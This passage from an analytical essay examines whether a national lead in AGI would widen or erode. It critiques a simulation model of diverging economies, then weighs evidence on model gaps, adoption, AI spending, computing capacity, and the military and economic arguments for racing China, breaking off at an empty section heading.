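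The calculation also doesn't match the model. It gives a steady difference in growth rates, so that the leader's technology gains about 0.5 a year on the follower's however far apart they are. In the model, λx multiplies the gap, so the leader pulls away faster as the gap widens. A λx of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Once it is twenty times as good, the leader is pulling away three times as fast as the estimate implies. Sytsma's fastest explosions are therefore more extreme than the evidence supports.

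### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew each one at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. He ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. The runs cover head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment. The strength of the head start also varied. At the middle of its range, the leader's technology would be 65 percent better than the follower's after one year, and at the top it would be seven times as good after two years.

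Sytsma counted how often the leader reached a hundred times the follower's income per person. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to reach that ratio. If the blocs then had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware spending in one year would equal the follower's total income over ten years.

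Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged in every combination of head start and investment speed. The hundredfold gap appeared in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start brought that gap sooner but hardly changed how many runs converged, because the head start does not appear in either condition for divergence.

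Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. Of the 82 that did not, 80 depended on the reinvestment loop and 2 on the flywheel alone. In the shorter account, Sytsma puts the median time to reach that gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

### How far the chosen ranges decide the result

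Sytsma concludes in the shorter account that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions", because 40 to 60 percent of runs reached the hundredfold mark. But these percentages depend heavily on the range from which λx is drawn. Every run with a positive λx diverges, and the range of −0.30 to 0.50 makes 62.5 percent of draws positive. With a range of −0.50 to 0.30, 37.5 percent would be positive.

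The shares of runs are therefore not probabilities. Sytsma does not call them forecasts, but a reader could easily take "about half of simulations" to mean "about a 50 percent chance". The published counts can be used to make a rough correction by estimating results separately for runs with positive and negative values of λx. By this estimate, about 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5 percent of those with a negative one. The table reweights these two groups for different probabilities of an intelligence explosion and keeps Sytsma's other ranges.

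| Assumed chance that λx is positive | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below a hundredfold | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 38% | 5% |
| 10% | 51% | 37% | 13% |
| 25% | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| 50% | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 21% | 28% | 51% |

Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore expect a lead to become overwhelming much less often than in the headline figures. Even the top row may be too high, because the ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma had no data for either and let both vary from 0 to 1. At the middle of those ranges, βρ is 0.25, while the strongest catch-up the model allows gives a λx·λz of only 0.108. A typical draw therefore passes the flywheel test easily, and only a shortage of hardware limits the gap.

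The runs in the third column diverge mathematically, but after 20 years the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma's verbal definition of a decisive economic advantage requires a gap that the follower cannot close in time to matter. A follower that still has about three-quarters of the leader's income after two decades does not obviously meet that definition. The mathematical test depends only on whether the gap is growing, so a lead passes whether it would take five years or a century to become important.

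The model also keeps the rate of catch-up the same however far behind the follower falls. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up got stronger as the gap grew, the gap would end up "very large, but finite" rather than growing forever. Its size depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Suppose λx starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the logarithmic gap. With no other feedback, the technology gap stops growing when the leader's technology is about seven times as good. If λx falls by only 0.02 per unit, the gap stops growing at about 150 times. Both gaps would be permanent, but a follower could tolerate the smaller one much more easily.

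### What a follower can do, and why it pays to act early

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. Under full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and disrupts the supply chains it needs to build more. Under ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. Sytsma models each response as a change in the parameters, at three strengths. The table shows the share of runs in which the follower avoided a hundredfold gap by year 20.

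| Follower's response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Without an intelligence explosion, the leader needs income to buy hardware and hardware to improve its technology, and strong denial weakens several of these steps at once. The 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 82 runs, but the difference between the columns is too large to be due to chance.

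In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap reinforces itself, and denial mostly affects what comes after. Sytsma lets denial reduce λx, but even strong denial lowers it by only 0.06, so a run with a λx of 0.30 still has 0.24 and keeps diverging. The low success rate therefore depends partly on an assumption about what a follower could do. A follower that could sabotage the leader's research enough to lower λx by 0.3 would do much better, though Sytsma did not test this.

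Acting earlier helped the follower. When it began strong denial while the gap was small, it averted about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in explosion cases. In the shorter account, Sytsma reports that weaker measures taken early worked better than stronger ones taken late, because feedback had less time to build up.

The follower gains more time by acting early. Suppose the logarithmic income gap grows by 20 percent a year, and the follower can slow this to 15 percent. If it acts when the leader has twice its income, it delays a hundredfold gap by about three years. If it waits until the leader has five times its income, the delay is less than two years. Even a stronger measure that slows the gap's growth to 13 percent gains slightly less time when taken at the fivefold gap than the milder one does at the twofold gap.

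In this example, acting early only gains the follower time. Once the head start has faded, the model has no point of no return, because neither condition for divergence depends on the size of the gap. A measure strong enough to reverse the feedback would work whether the gap was twofold or fiftyfold, although recovery from the larger gap would take longer. A weaker measure would eventually fail no matter when the follower took it. Consistent with this, in the simulations without an explosion, the success rate of strong denial changed little when the follower acted somewhat later, while weak and medium denial lost more of their effect. Many of the gaps that early action "averted" might therefore have reached a hundredfold if the simulations had run past year 20.

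Real followers probably have a stronger reason to act early than those in the model. In the simulations, denial costs nothing and is as easy for a follower with a tenth of the leader's income as for one with half. A real government would have less money, fewer engineers and fewer allies as it fell behind, and some measures would no longer be possible.

But early action may also be a mistake. In Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, temporary and permanent gaps follow the same path while the head start lasts, so a follower cannot tell from the size of a gap whether it will close. Sytsma advises governments to watch the feedbacks: how quickly AI is spreading through the economy, how much of the income from it goes into hardware, and how much using AI improves it. These are hard to measure in a government's own economy and harder in a rival's. Fear of missing the period when action works best could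 give a government a motive to use force, although the model includes only economic measures.

### When human workers still matter

Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly. Once AI workers far outnumber humans, doubling the number of AI workers then nearly doubles a bloc's labour. If some work still needs people, additional AI workers add less.

An appendix gives Sytsma's reply to this objection. It replaces the simple sum of human and AI labour with a formula that includes a parameter σ for how easily one can take the place of the other. The percentage increase in a bloc's effective labour from one percent more AI labour is then

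(ηa)^ε / (1 + (ηa)^ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

and ηa is the amount of AI labour for each unit of human labour. With σ at 2, one percent more AI labour adds half a percent when there are equal amounts of each, and 0.91 percent when there is a hundred times as much AI labour. Human workers weaken the feedback at first, but the effect fades as AI spreads. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution mainly affects how fast and how far the blocs diverge.

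This reply works only if σ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti's weak links correspond to values below 1, though for substitution between tasks instead of between humans and machines. With σ at 0.5, one percent more AI labour raises effective labour by half a percent when human and AI labour are equal, but by only 0.01 percent when there is a hundred times as much AI labour. Effective labour then approaches a ceiling that depends on the number of people. If a leader kept building data centres, its income would hardly rise, so it would have little extra money to reinvest. Its technology might still improve enough to keep it ahead, but the flywheel and the reinvestment loop would be much weaker. Sytsma's reply therefore answers economists who think AGI will be a good but imperfect substitute for human labour, but not those who think some human work will remain essential.

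### Other countries, and a leader that is ahead only in some areas

The model has no third countries, alliances or explicit trade. Catch-up happens at a fixed rate, whether or not the blocs sell to each other. In reality, trade could widen or narrow the gap. Sytsma points out that a follower able to buy the leader's AI products may gain from them and also have less reason to develop its own.

The model leaves out other countries. This matters most for ecosystem containment, which in practice would mean persuading those countries not to use the leader's AI. Containment succeeded in 10 to 19 percent of the simulations without an explosion, but the simulations cannot show whether Europe or India would agree to take part. Other countries could also supply a follower with chips, customers or capital, or join the leader and make its bloc too large to match.

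In Sytsma's simulations, the leader also never begins behind in technology, deployment or hardware. Yet in the shorter account Sytsma suggests that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage that does not depend on having the best models. The equations can describe a contest in which each country leads in a different area. If the flywheel has β equal to ρ, λx equal to λz, and feedback strong enough for divergence, a country that is 10 percent ahead in technology but 20 percent behind in deployment will eventually fall behind in both, because its weakness in deployment outweighs its lead in technology. If β and ρ differ, the result can too, so it may be unclear at first which rival is the follower.

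### When the leader restricts the follower

In the simulations, only the follower uses denial, to slow the leader down. Under the most prominent denial policy today, however, the United States, usually considered the leader in the most capable models, restricts China's access to advanced chips. Sytsma does not simulate such controls, but remarks that they may be "necessary but not sufficient" for keeping a lead, because deployment and infrastructure also matter.

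The flywheel condition gives some idea of what the leader's restrictions could do. Suppose λx and λz are −0.2, and β and ρ are 0.15. Then βρ is 0.0225, which is less than λxλz, at 0.04, so the follower is catching up. If the restrictions cut the rate of catch-up in half, λx and λz become −0.1 and their product falls to 0.01. The gap now widens, even though the leader's own technology has not improved.

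Restrictions can also weaken the leader's own feedback, because losing foreign customers would leave it with less experience from which to improve its AI. If β falls from 0.15 to 0.05 as a result, βρ drops to 0.0075 and the gap closes again, though more slowly than it would have without restrictions. The follower may also respond by building its own industry to replace the imports it has lost, which would speed up its catch-up in hardware.

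## The case that AI leads erode, and what the evidence shows

Britain once tried to protect its industrial lead with restrictions of this kind, and they failed. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers. It banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen in 1774, and of tools for working iron in 1785. Skilled workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the mill's spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the one on exporting machinery in 1843.

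However, Britain kept its lead long after its secrets had spread. *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982), by the historian Paul Bairoch, estimates each country's share of world manufacturing.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
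| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

Britain's share was still higher in 1880 than in 1860, although Slater had left ninety years earlier and the last ban had ended in 1843. The United States overtook Britain only between 1880 and 1900, about a century after it got the machines. The lead did erode, but too slowly to reassure a government that had fallen behind in 1800.

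### Why copying the machines was not enough

In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that historians pay too much attention to cotton, the fast-growing new industry of the time. He argues that Britain stayed ahead of France and the Netherlands for so long because iron machinery gradually spread through its whole economy. Slater could memorize the design of a spinning machine, but he could not take with him the thousands of workshops able to make, repair and adapt machines.

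Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) turns this into a general theory. Ding argues that countries rise by widely spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. The gains come from the whole economy over decades, and they go to the country that trains the most people to apply the technology, which need not be the one that invented it. By contrast, an older view holds that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting monopoly profits until others catch up.

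Ding applies the theory to two later contests. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the period, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. It also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan never did, and he argues that this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

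Three contests are a small sample, and the winners had other advantages. The United States had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron, which would have helped it pass Britain and Germany even if its engineers had been no better. But the theory does explain why countries have so often led in a technology without gaining much power from it, which a focus on invention cannot explain.

Applied to AI, Ding's theory suggests that being the first to build AGI would matter much less than using it well, which is reassuring for a country a few months behind in research. But a country that spreads AI through its economy faster than its rivals could stay ahead for generations, as Britain did, so the theory does not predict that countries will end up level. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If he is right,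 the United States not only leads in AI models but is also more likely to use them widely.

AGI might also break the pattern. In Ding's cases, people with the skills to adapt a general technology to particular uses were scarce. AGI under the strict definition could supply those skills, so a country that had it could add the equivalent of a million engineers by building data centres. The pattern would then hold only if something other than a shortage of skills slowed adoption.

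### Why adoption may take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and expect each to move at its own pace.

In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan listed what slows progress at each stage. Researchers crowd into the same few methods. A model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable for a law firm, because a lawyer's work differs from answering exam questions. Users need time to learn what a product is good for. Then organisations have to change how they work, and sometimes legislators have to change the law.

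Reorganisation was the slowest part of electrification. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Some institutions never make such changes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's later restatement, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising.

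Many of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an intelligence explosion to remove them. A better model cannot change a hospital's liability rules or make two departments share their records. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the effects of AI will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so evidence about adoption could change someone's mind about their forecast, but a disappointing model or a breakthrough should not.

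This argument is weakest for new companies. A firm founded around AI has no old departments to reorganise. If AGI can do all of the firm's work, the firm can undercut established companies without waiting for them to change, and a government that wants growth can remove the legal barriers it faces. Regulated industries such as medicine and aviation would still change slowly, but a country might gain a large lead from software, research and manufacturing alone.

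Slow adoption also affects both leaders and followers. If AI takes thirty years to spread through the American economy, the United States cannot pull far ahead in five, and China and Europe have time to copy what works. But a follower with slower institutions than the leader's would fall further behind over that time. Narayanan's slides also describe a feedback loop from adoption to innovation. He argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Sytsma's deployment flywheel works the same way, but faster. If Narayanan is right about the loop and its speed, a lead could still reinforce itself, but rivals would have much longer to respond.

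### The case for coming second

A country could also decide not to compete over models. In *The smart second mover* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano and the investor Jesús Saa-Requejo advise Europe to let others pay to develop the models and concentrate on using them. They compare Europe with nineteenth-century America and Germany, which did not invent the new machinery but had the size and the industries to apply it. Europe has a large market, educated workers and strong companies in machinery, medicines and cars. It is far behind in models, and its energy costs are two to three times those in the United States.

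Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) that the companies that make AI models will often not be the ones that profit from AI. A business can switch from one language model to another by changing a setting, whereas Facebook users cannot easily leave because their friends are there. Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what companies can charge for the best models. The most used Chinese model at the time cost $1.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

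Model makers also have to spend their income on the next model to stay ahead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare them to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent all its scanner revenue on keeping its lead.

They add that most users are held back by something other than the intelligence of the models. A tax authority could already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it must justify every decision legally and defend it on appeal, and a newer model helps little with that. The United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records under a 2009 law. More than a decade later, doctors spend about half their day completing records and a quarter of it with patients.

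If this is right, a country can fall behind in models without falling behind in income. It would also have less reason to fight over who builds AGI first, since the winner would sell it cheaply to everyone. But the argument applies only while several companies compete and are willing to sell. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that access could be "rationed or weaponised", and they want middle powers to pay for a shared open model, one or two tiers behind the best, as insurance. They also concede that a model maker might keep its lead where it can learn from how customers use its model. They give coding as a possible example and self-improving AI as the extreme case.

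They see much less opportunity for followers in hardware, where they expect chip suppliers to remain few and powerful. AI accounted for 9 percent of the output of the Taiwanese company TSMC's N3 chip-making process in 2025, and they cite projections of 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Large buyers have tied up supply in multi-year contracts. A newcomer can switch models in an afternoon but may have to wait years for chips. Europe is stronger in hardware than in models because chipmakers depend on ASML and the German optics company Zeiss.

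Second movers have to act to catch up. *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* observes that little of Europe's public spending, which makes up as much as half of the continent's output, involves AI. America and Germany caught up with Britain by building their own factories. If Europe only bought AI services, it would be following a different path.

### How long a lead in models lasts

The evidence on models favours the view that leads erode. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best models by four months. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, though it measured only their skill at cyber tasks. If American companies hold a technical advantage for only a few months, rivals must be catching up very quickly through copying and independent invention.

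These estimates measure slightly different things. Open models are not all Chinese, and a model's cyber skill may not reflect its skill at other work. The estimates also compare only models that outsiders can test, while a company may use a better one internally for months before releasing it. A secret model that speeds up research would give its owner the most important kind of lead, and a comparison of public models would miss it.

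According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, American models keep a clear lead across a wide range of tests. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that leads on these tests change hands every month and give no lasting advantage. Both can be true if American companies keep overtaking one another while Chinese companies match each leading model a few months later, without ever taking the lead themselves.

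A short delay is also not evidence that the follower could keep up alone. The delay is four months under today's fairly open conditions, and it could lengthen if the leading companies stopped publishing and selling their best work. It could be lengthening already. A commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who had co-written a proposal for a European AI laboratory, interpreted a US government evaluation of a DeepSeek model as a sign that Chinese open models are falling further behind.

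### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An intelligence explosion is the quickest way to turn a short lead into a long one, and there are some signs of the automation it would require. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

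A rapid rise in automation need not bring a similar rise in speed. If the 26 percent is a share of research time and Claude does its part instantly, the remaining 74 percent still takes as long as before, so research becomes at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the share reached 90 percent, the limit would be ten times as fast. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes when automation is nearly complete, and today's modest effect is a poor guide to what would happen then.

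Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, find that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. This is evidence against claims that an explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence about whether one will begin, because the share of automated work has been changing quickly.

Even a real acceleration would not necessarily widen the gap between countries. If Chinese companies get equally capable AI researchers four months later, their progress speeds up four months later too. The technology gap reinforces itself only if the leader's research speeds up more than the follower's for a sustained period. To test this, researchers would need comparable figures from both Chinese and American laboratories.

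### Adoption in the United States and China

Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly than the models are improving. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, reaching 80 percent would take about ten more years, although adoption often speeds up midway before slowing. These figures count a firm as a user even if it uses AI for only one minor task. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the Stanford AI Index for 2026, which finds that the use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, is still below 10 percent in nearly all business functions.

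These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast better than they fit a fast deployment flywheel. But the flywheel depends on use improving the technology in ways that rivals cannot copy, and the figures do not show whether this is happening. Coding could be an early exception, because programmers adopted AI quickly and their work gives clear feedback about what succeeded.

China has made adoption its priority. JPMorganChase's research centre describes an American strategy that concentrates on the most advanced models and a Chinese one that aims to spread cheap, good-enough models quickly across the economy. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. Local officials who have to meet these targets may overstate adoption.

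No recent survey compares AI use by American and Chinese firms as carefully as the Census measures it among American firms. A 2024 survey of 1,600 decision-makers for the software company SAS shows that which country leads depends on how adoption is defined. In China, 83 percent said their organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent in the United States. But 24 percent of the American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19 percent of the Chinese ones. Full implementation is closer to what Ding means by diffusion.

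CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that contrasting an American focus on the frontier with a Chinese focus on diffusion hides weaknesses on both sides. China's strategy of diffusion also may not succeed. Ding expects the United States to spread the technology better, while China's government is trying to outdo it. The adoption figures do not yet show which country will do better.

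### Spending and computing capacity

The strongest evidence for a widening gap is investment. Brookings puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. A count made after the companies' first-quarter results, cited by Tom's Hardware, put them at about $725 billion. These figures are 2.0 and 2.2 percent of the IMF's forecast for US GDP.

That 2.2 percent is within Sytsma's range of 0.3 to 10 percent. It is below the 3.6 percent at which the hardware-reinvestment loop began to widen the gap in the earlier example, where learning from use was strong and followers closed a fifth of the gap each year. If followers catch up more slowly, less spending is enough. At 2.2 percent, the loop widens the gap if they close less than about 15 percent of it a year in both technology and hardware. Nobody has measured that rate for AI, so a self-reinforcing lead is possible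 at current spending, but we don't know whether one exists.

The comparison is also rough, because the four companies' plans include warehouses, offices and data centres abroad, while the total leaves out other companies that build for AI. More importantly, the loop requires income from AI to pay for the hardware, but much of today's spending comes from profits on advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, or from investors who expect AI income later. If that income is lower than expected, spending could fall as quickly as it rose.

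China spends far less on AI than the United States, at least by the available figures for private companies. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put private AI investment in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or about 0.9 percent of American output and less than 0.1 percent of Chinese output. These totals leave out government money, which matters more in China, but state funds would have to be very large to make up the difference.

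Computing capacity is similarly uneven. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent. The dataset covered at most a fifth of the world's total and ended in March 2025, before most of the current construction. It may also undercount China, where companies have reason to conceal their chips. Still, China's share of computing capacity was then smaller than its share of world output on either measure.

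In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing capacity and the race to AGI. But if adoption matters more, five times the chips may bring much less than five times the benefit.

### How the gap in models can stay narrow while others widen

Models are easy to copy because they are information. Once a company has trained one, or downloaded an open one, it can run the same model in every data centre it owns. Each data centre, however, has to be built separately, with chips, power lines and transformers that no one else can use at the same time.

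Suppose two countries always have equally good models, but A can run five AI workers for every one that B can run. If A's capacity grows by 50 percent a year and B's by 30 percent, after five years A can run about ten for every one in B. Tests of the models would still find no gap. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek. Its efficient methods also spread to American companies, which could then get more work out of their larger stock of chips.

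Whether the extra AI workers raise income depends on how useful they are. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would expect little benefit if companies can't reorganise around them, and Jones and Tonetti would expect little if essential tasks still need people. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) estimated what might happen without those limits by comparing a simulated economy that uses AI only to assist people with one in which AI agents can replace people and copy themselves. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average with agents, and 2.6 points higher in the median simulation.

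The two best predictors of that difference were the rate of investment in computing and the number of useful agents each unit of computing could run. In about 2 percent of simulations, the economy with agents grew more slowly because its agents were inefficient and short of computing capacity. The study looks at a single economy and assumes that agents are safe and can fully replace workers, so it cannot show how far two countries would diverge. But it suggests that two countries with the same models could grow at very different rates if only one had the data centres and laws to let agents work.

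Faster growth also makes a fixed delay more important, as in Davidson's example. If the follower reaches each level of output a time D after the leader, and output doubles every T, then the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(D/T)

The table applies this to a four-month delay, like the one Epoch finds for models, and to a two-year delay, which might be closer to the time a follower needs to build the data centres and reorganise its firms.

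| Growth of output | Leader's advantage with a four-month delay | Leader's advantage with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1% | 6% |
| Doubles every two years | 12% | 2 times |
| Doubles every year | 26% | 4 times |
| Doubles every four months | 2 times | 64 times |

At today's growth rate, a four-month lead is hardly worth fighting over. If output doubled every four months, the same lead would give the leader twice the follower's output. That ratio would hold as long as the growth rate and the length of the lead stayed the same. With a fixed lead, the ratio rises only while growth is accelerating, and it falls if growth slows.

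A follower's delay in matching the leader's models matters less here than its delay in putting them to use. A follower that copies a model in four months but needs two years to deploy it is two years behind in output. Measures of model quality therefore tend to understate how far behind a follower would be in a fast-growing economy.

### What would change the assessment

So far, the evidence on models and adoption suggests that AI leads will erode, while the evidence on spending and computing capacity suggests that they will widen.

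| Evidence | Leads are more likely to erode if | Leads are more likely to widen if |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Followers stay within months of the leader even when it stops publishing and selling its best work | The delay grows, or leading companies keep much better models for internal use |
| AI research | Companies automate most of the work but progress no faster | Automation speeds up research at the leading companies and followers cannot match it |
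| Adoption | Firms get similar benefits from older or open models | Countries with wider use improve their AI in ways that others cannot copy |
| Reinvestment | Spending falls because AI income disappoints | AI income pays for a rising share of spending, and the leader's share of computing capacity grows |

Income per person is the most direct measure of a decisive economic advantage, but it would probably be the last to change. China could keep catching up in income for years through ordinary investment and better schooling, even as the gap in data centres widened. Differences in computing capacity would become the main cause of the income gap only once AI did a large part of the work in both countries. A follower that waited until the problem showed up in its own growth figures would by then be years behind in building data centres.

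## The case that a state must win the race

A government that doesn't know whether an AI lead will last can still decide to race for one, because it will have wasted some money if the lead fades but may never get another chance if a rival gains a permanent lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays in which he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

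His argument has four steps. Some country will gain a decisive advantage from AGI, or from the superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human) that he expects to follow it. A hostile country with that advantage will use it. If one side holds back, the other will gain the advantage. A country with a comfortable lead can take time to work on safety and set the terms on which others get the technology.

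American officials made shorter versions of these claims in autumn 2026. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, President Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He did not say what winning meant. It could mean military dominance or a larger share of world markets, and the case for racing differs between the two.

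### Military power

Aschenbrenner's model is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The American-led coalition had few if any more troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As in Kokotajlo's argument, a lead of two or three years would then be enough. But at ten times the usual rate, the four-month lead that Epoch finds in today's models would equal only a little over three years of normal progress. For it to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as usual. A shorter lead therefore makes his argument depend more on a rapid intelligence explosion, which he thinks could make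 even a few months decisive, because the leader might have superhuman hackers while the follower's AI was only about as good as people.

He also argues that superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. The Gulf War doesn't show whether a technological lead could do this, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

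The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He points out that nobody can test a disarming strike under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its plans at random. If its missiles could no longer get through, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

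The defender has the advantage because a large arsenal is hard to destroy completely. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, independently of the others, ten will survive on average. To have even a 50 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7 percent per warhead.

Fearon concludes that getting to AGI first is unlikely to give a military advantage large enough to justify panic or dangerous policies now. His argument is strongest for invasion and other threats to a nuclear state's survival. It is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and a much richer country could still pressure a nuclear state over matters not worth a nuclear war.

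### Markets, standards and income

The economic argument for winning holds even if no one builds superintelligence. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) claims that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. If other countries build on American chips and models, American companies earn income and American technical standards become the default. Competitors then have to follow those standards or persuade customers to switch.

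*America's AI Action Plan* therefore calls for exporting American AI to allies. Its online summary describes turning today's lead into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. This is close to Davidson's picture of a bloc that trades internally and keeps its technology from everyone else.

The memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) goes further, presenting AGI as the successor to mechanisation, electrification and digitisation. It says decisive action would give the United States "dominance for the next century". It recommends several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, including a computing cluster on a military installation near Washington under a general's command, and a national bank to finance infrastructure.

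The memo's historical examples do not support its emphasis on getting there first. In Ding's account of electricity and computers, the gains went to the countries that used them most widely. The Action Plan itself identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as a bottleneck to benefiting from AI. The economic argument is therefore a good reason to train workers, build power plants and sell abroad, but a weaker reason to reach AGI first regardless of the consequences.

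Many of the benefits don't depend on beating anyone. In December 2026 Trump planned a visit to TSMC's chip factory in Arizona to promote AI as a source of jobs. TSMC employs 3,500 people in the state and has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States, according to WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*. Those workers would earn the same wages if China had an equally good factory.

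Standards are closer to zero-sum because only one country's can be the default. But Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that a business can change models by changing a setting, which suggests that customers may be harder to lock in than the Action Plan assumes.

On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He added that the United States was first, China was second and "there really is no third place". The threat conflicts with the Action Plan's aim of spreading American AI and hardware around the world, since foreign customers often want data centres nearby. It makes more sense as an attempt to keep China from gaining control of computing capacity.

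Aschenbrenner links the economic argument to the military one through growth, which he thinks automated labour could raise to tens of percent a year. If the leading country grew by 30 percent a year and the others by 3 percent, its output relative to theirs would rise tenfold in a decade, and it could devote some of that output to drones and missile interceptors. This version of the argument requires that fast growth not spread to other countries, the condition Davidson found hardest to satisfy.

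### What a hostile winner might do

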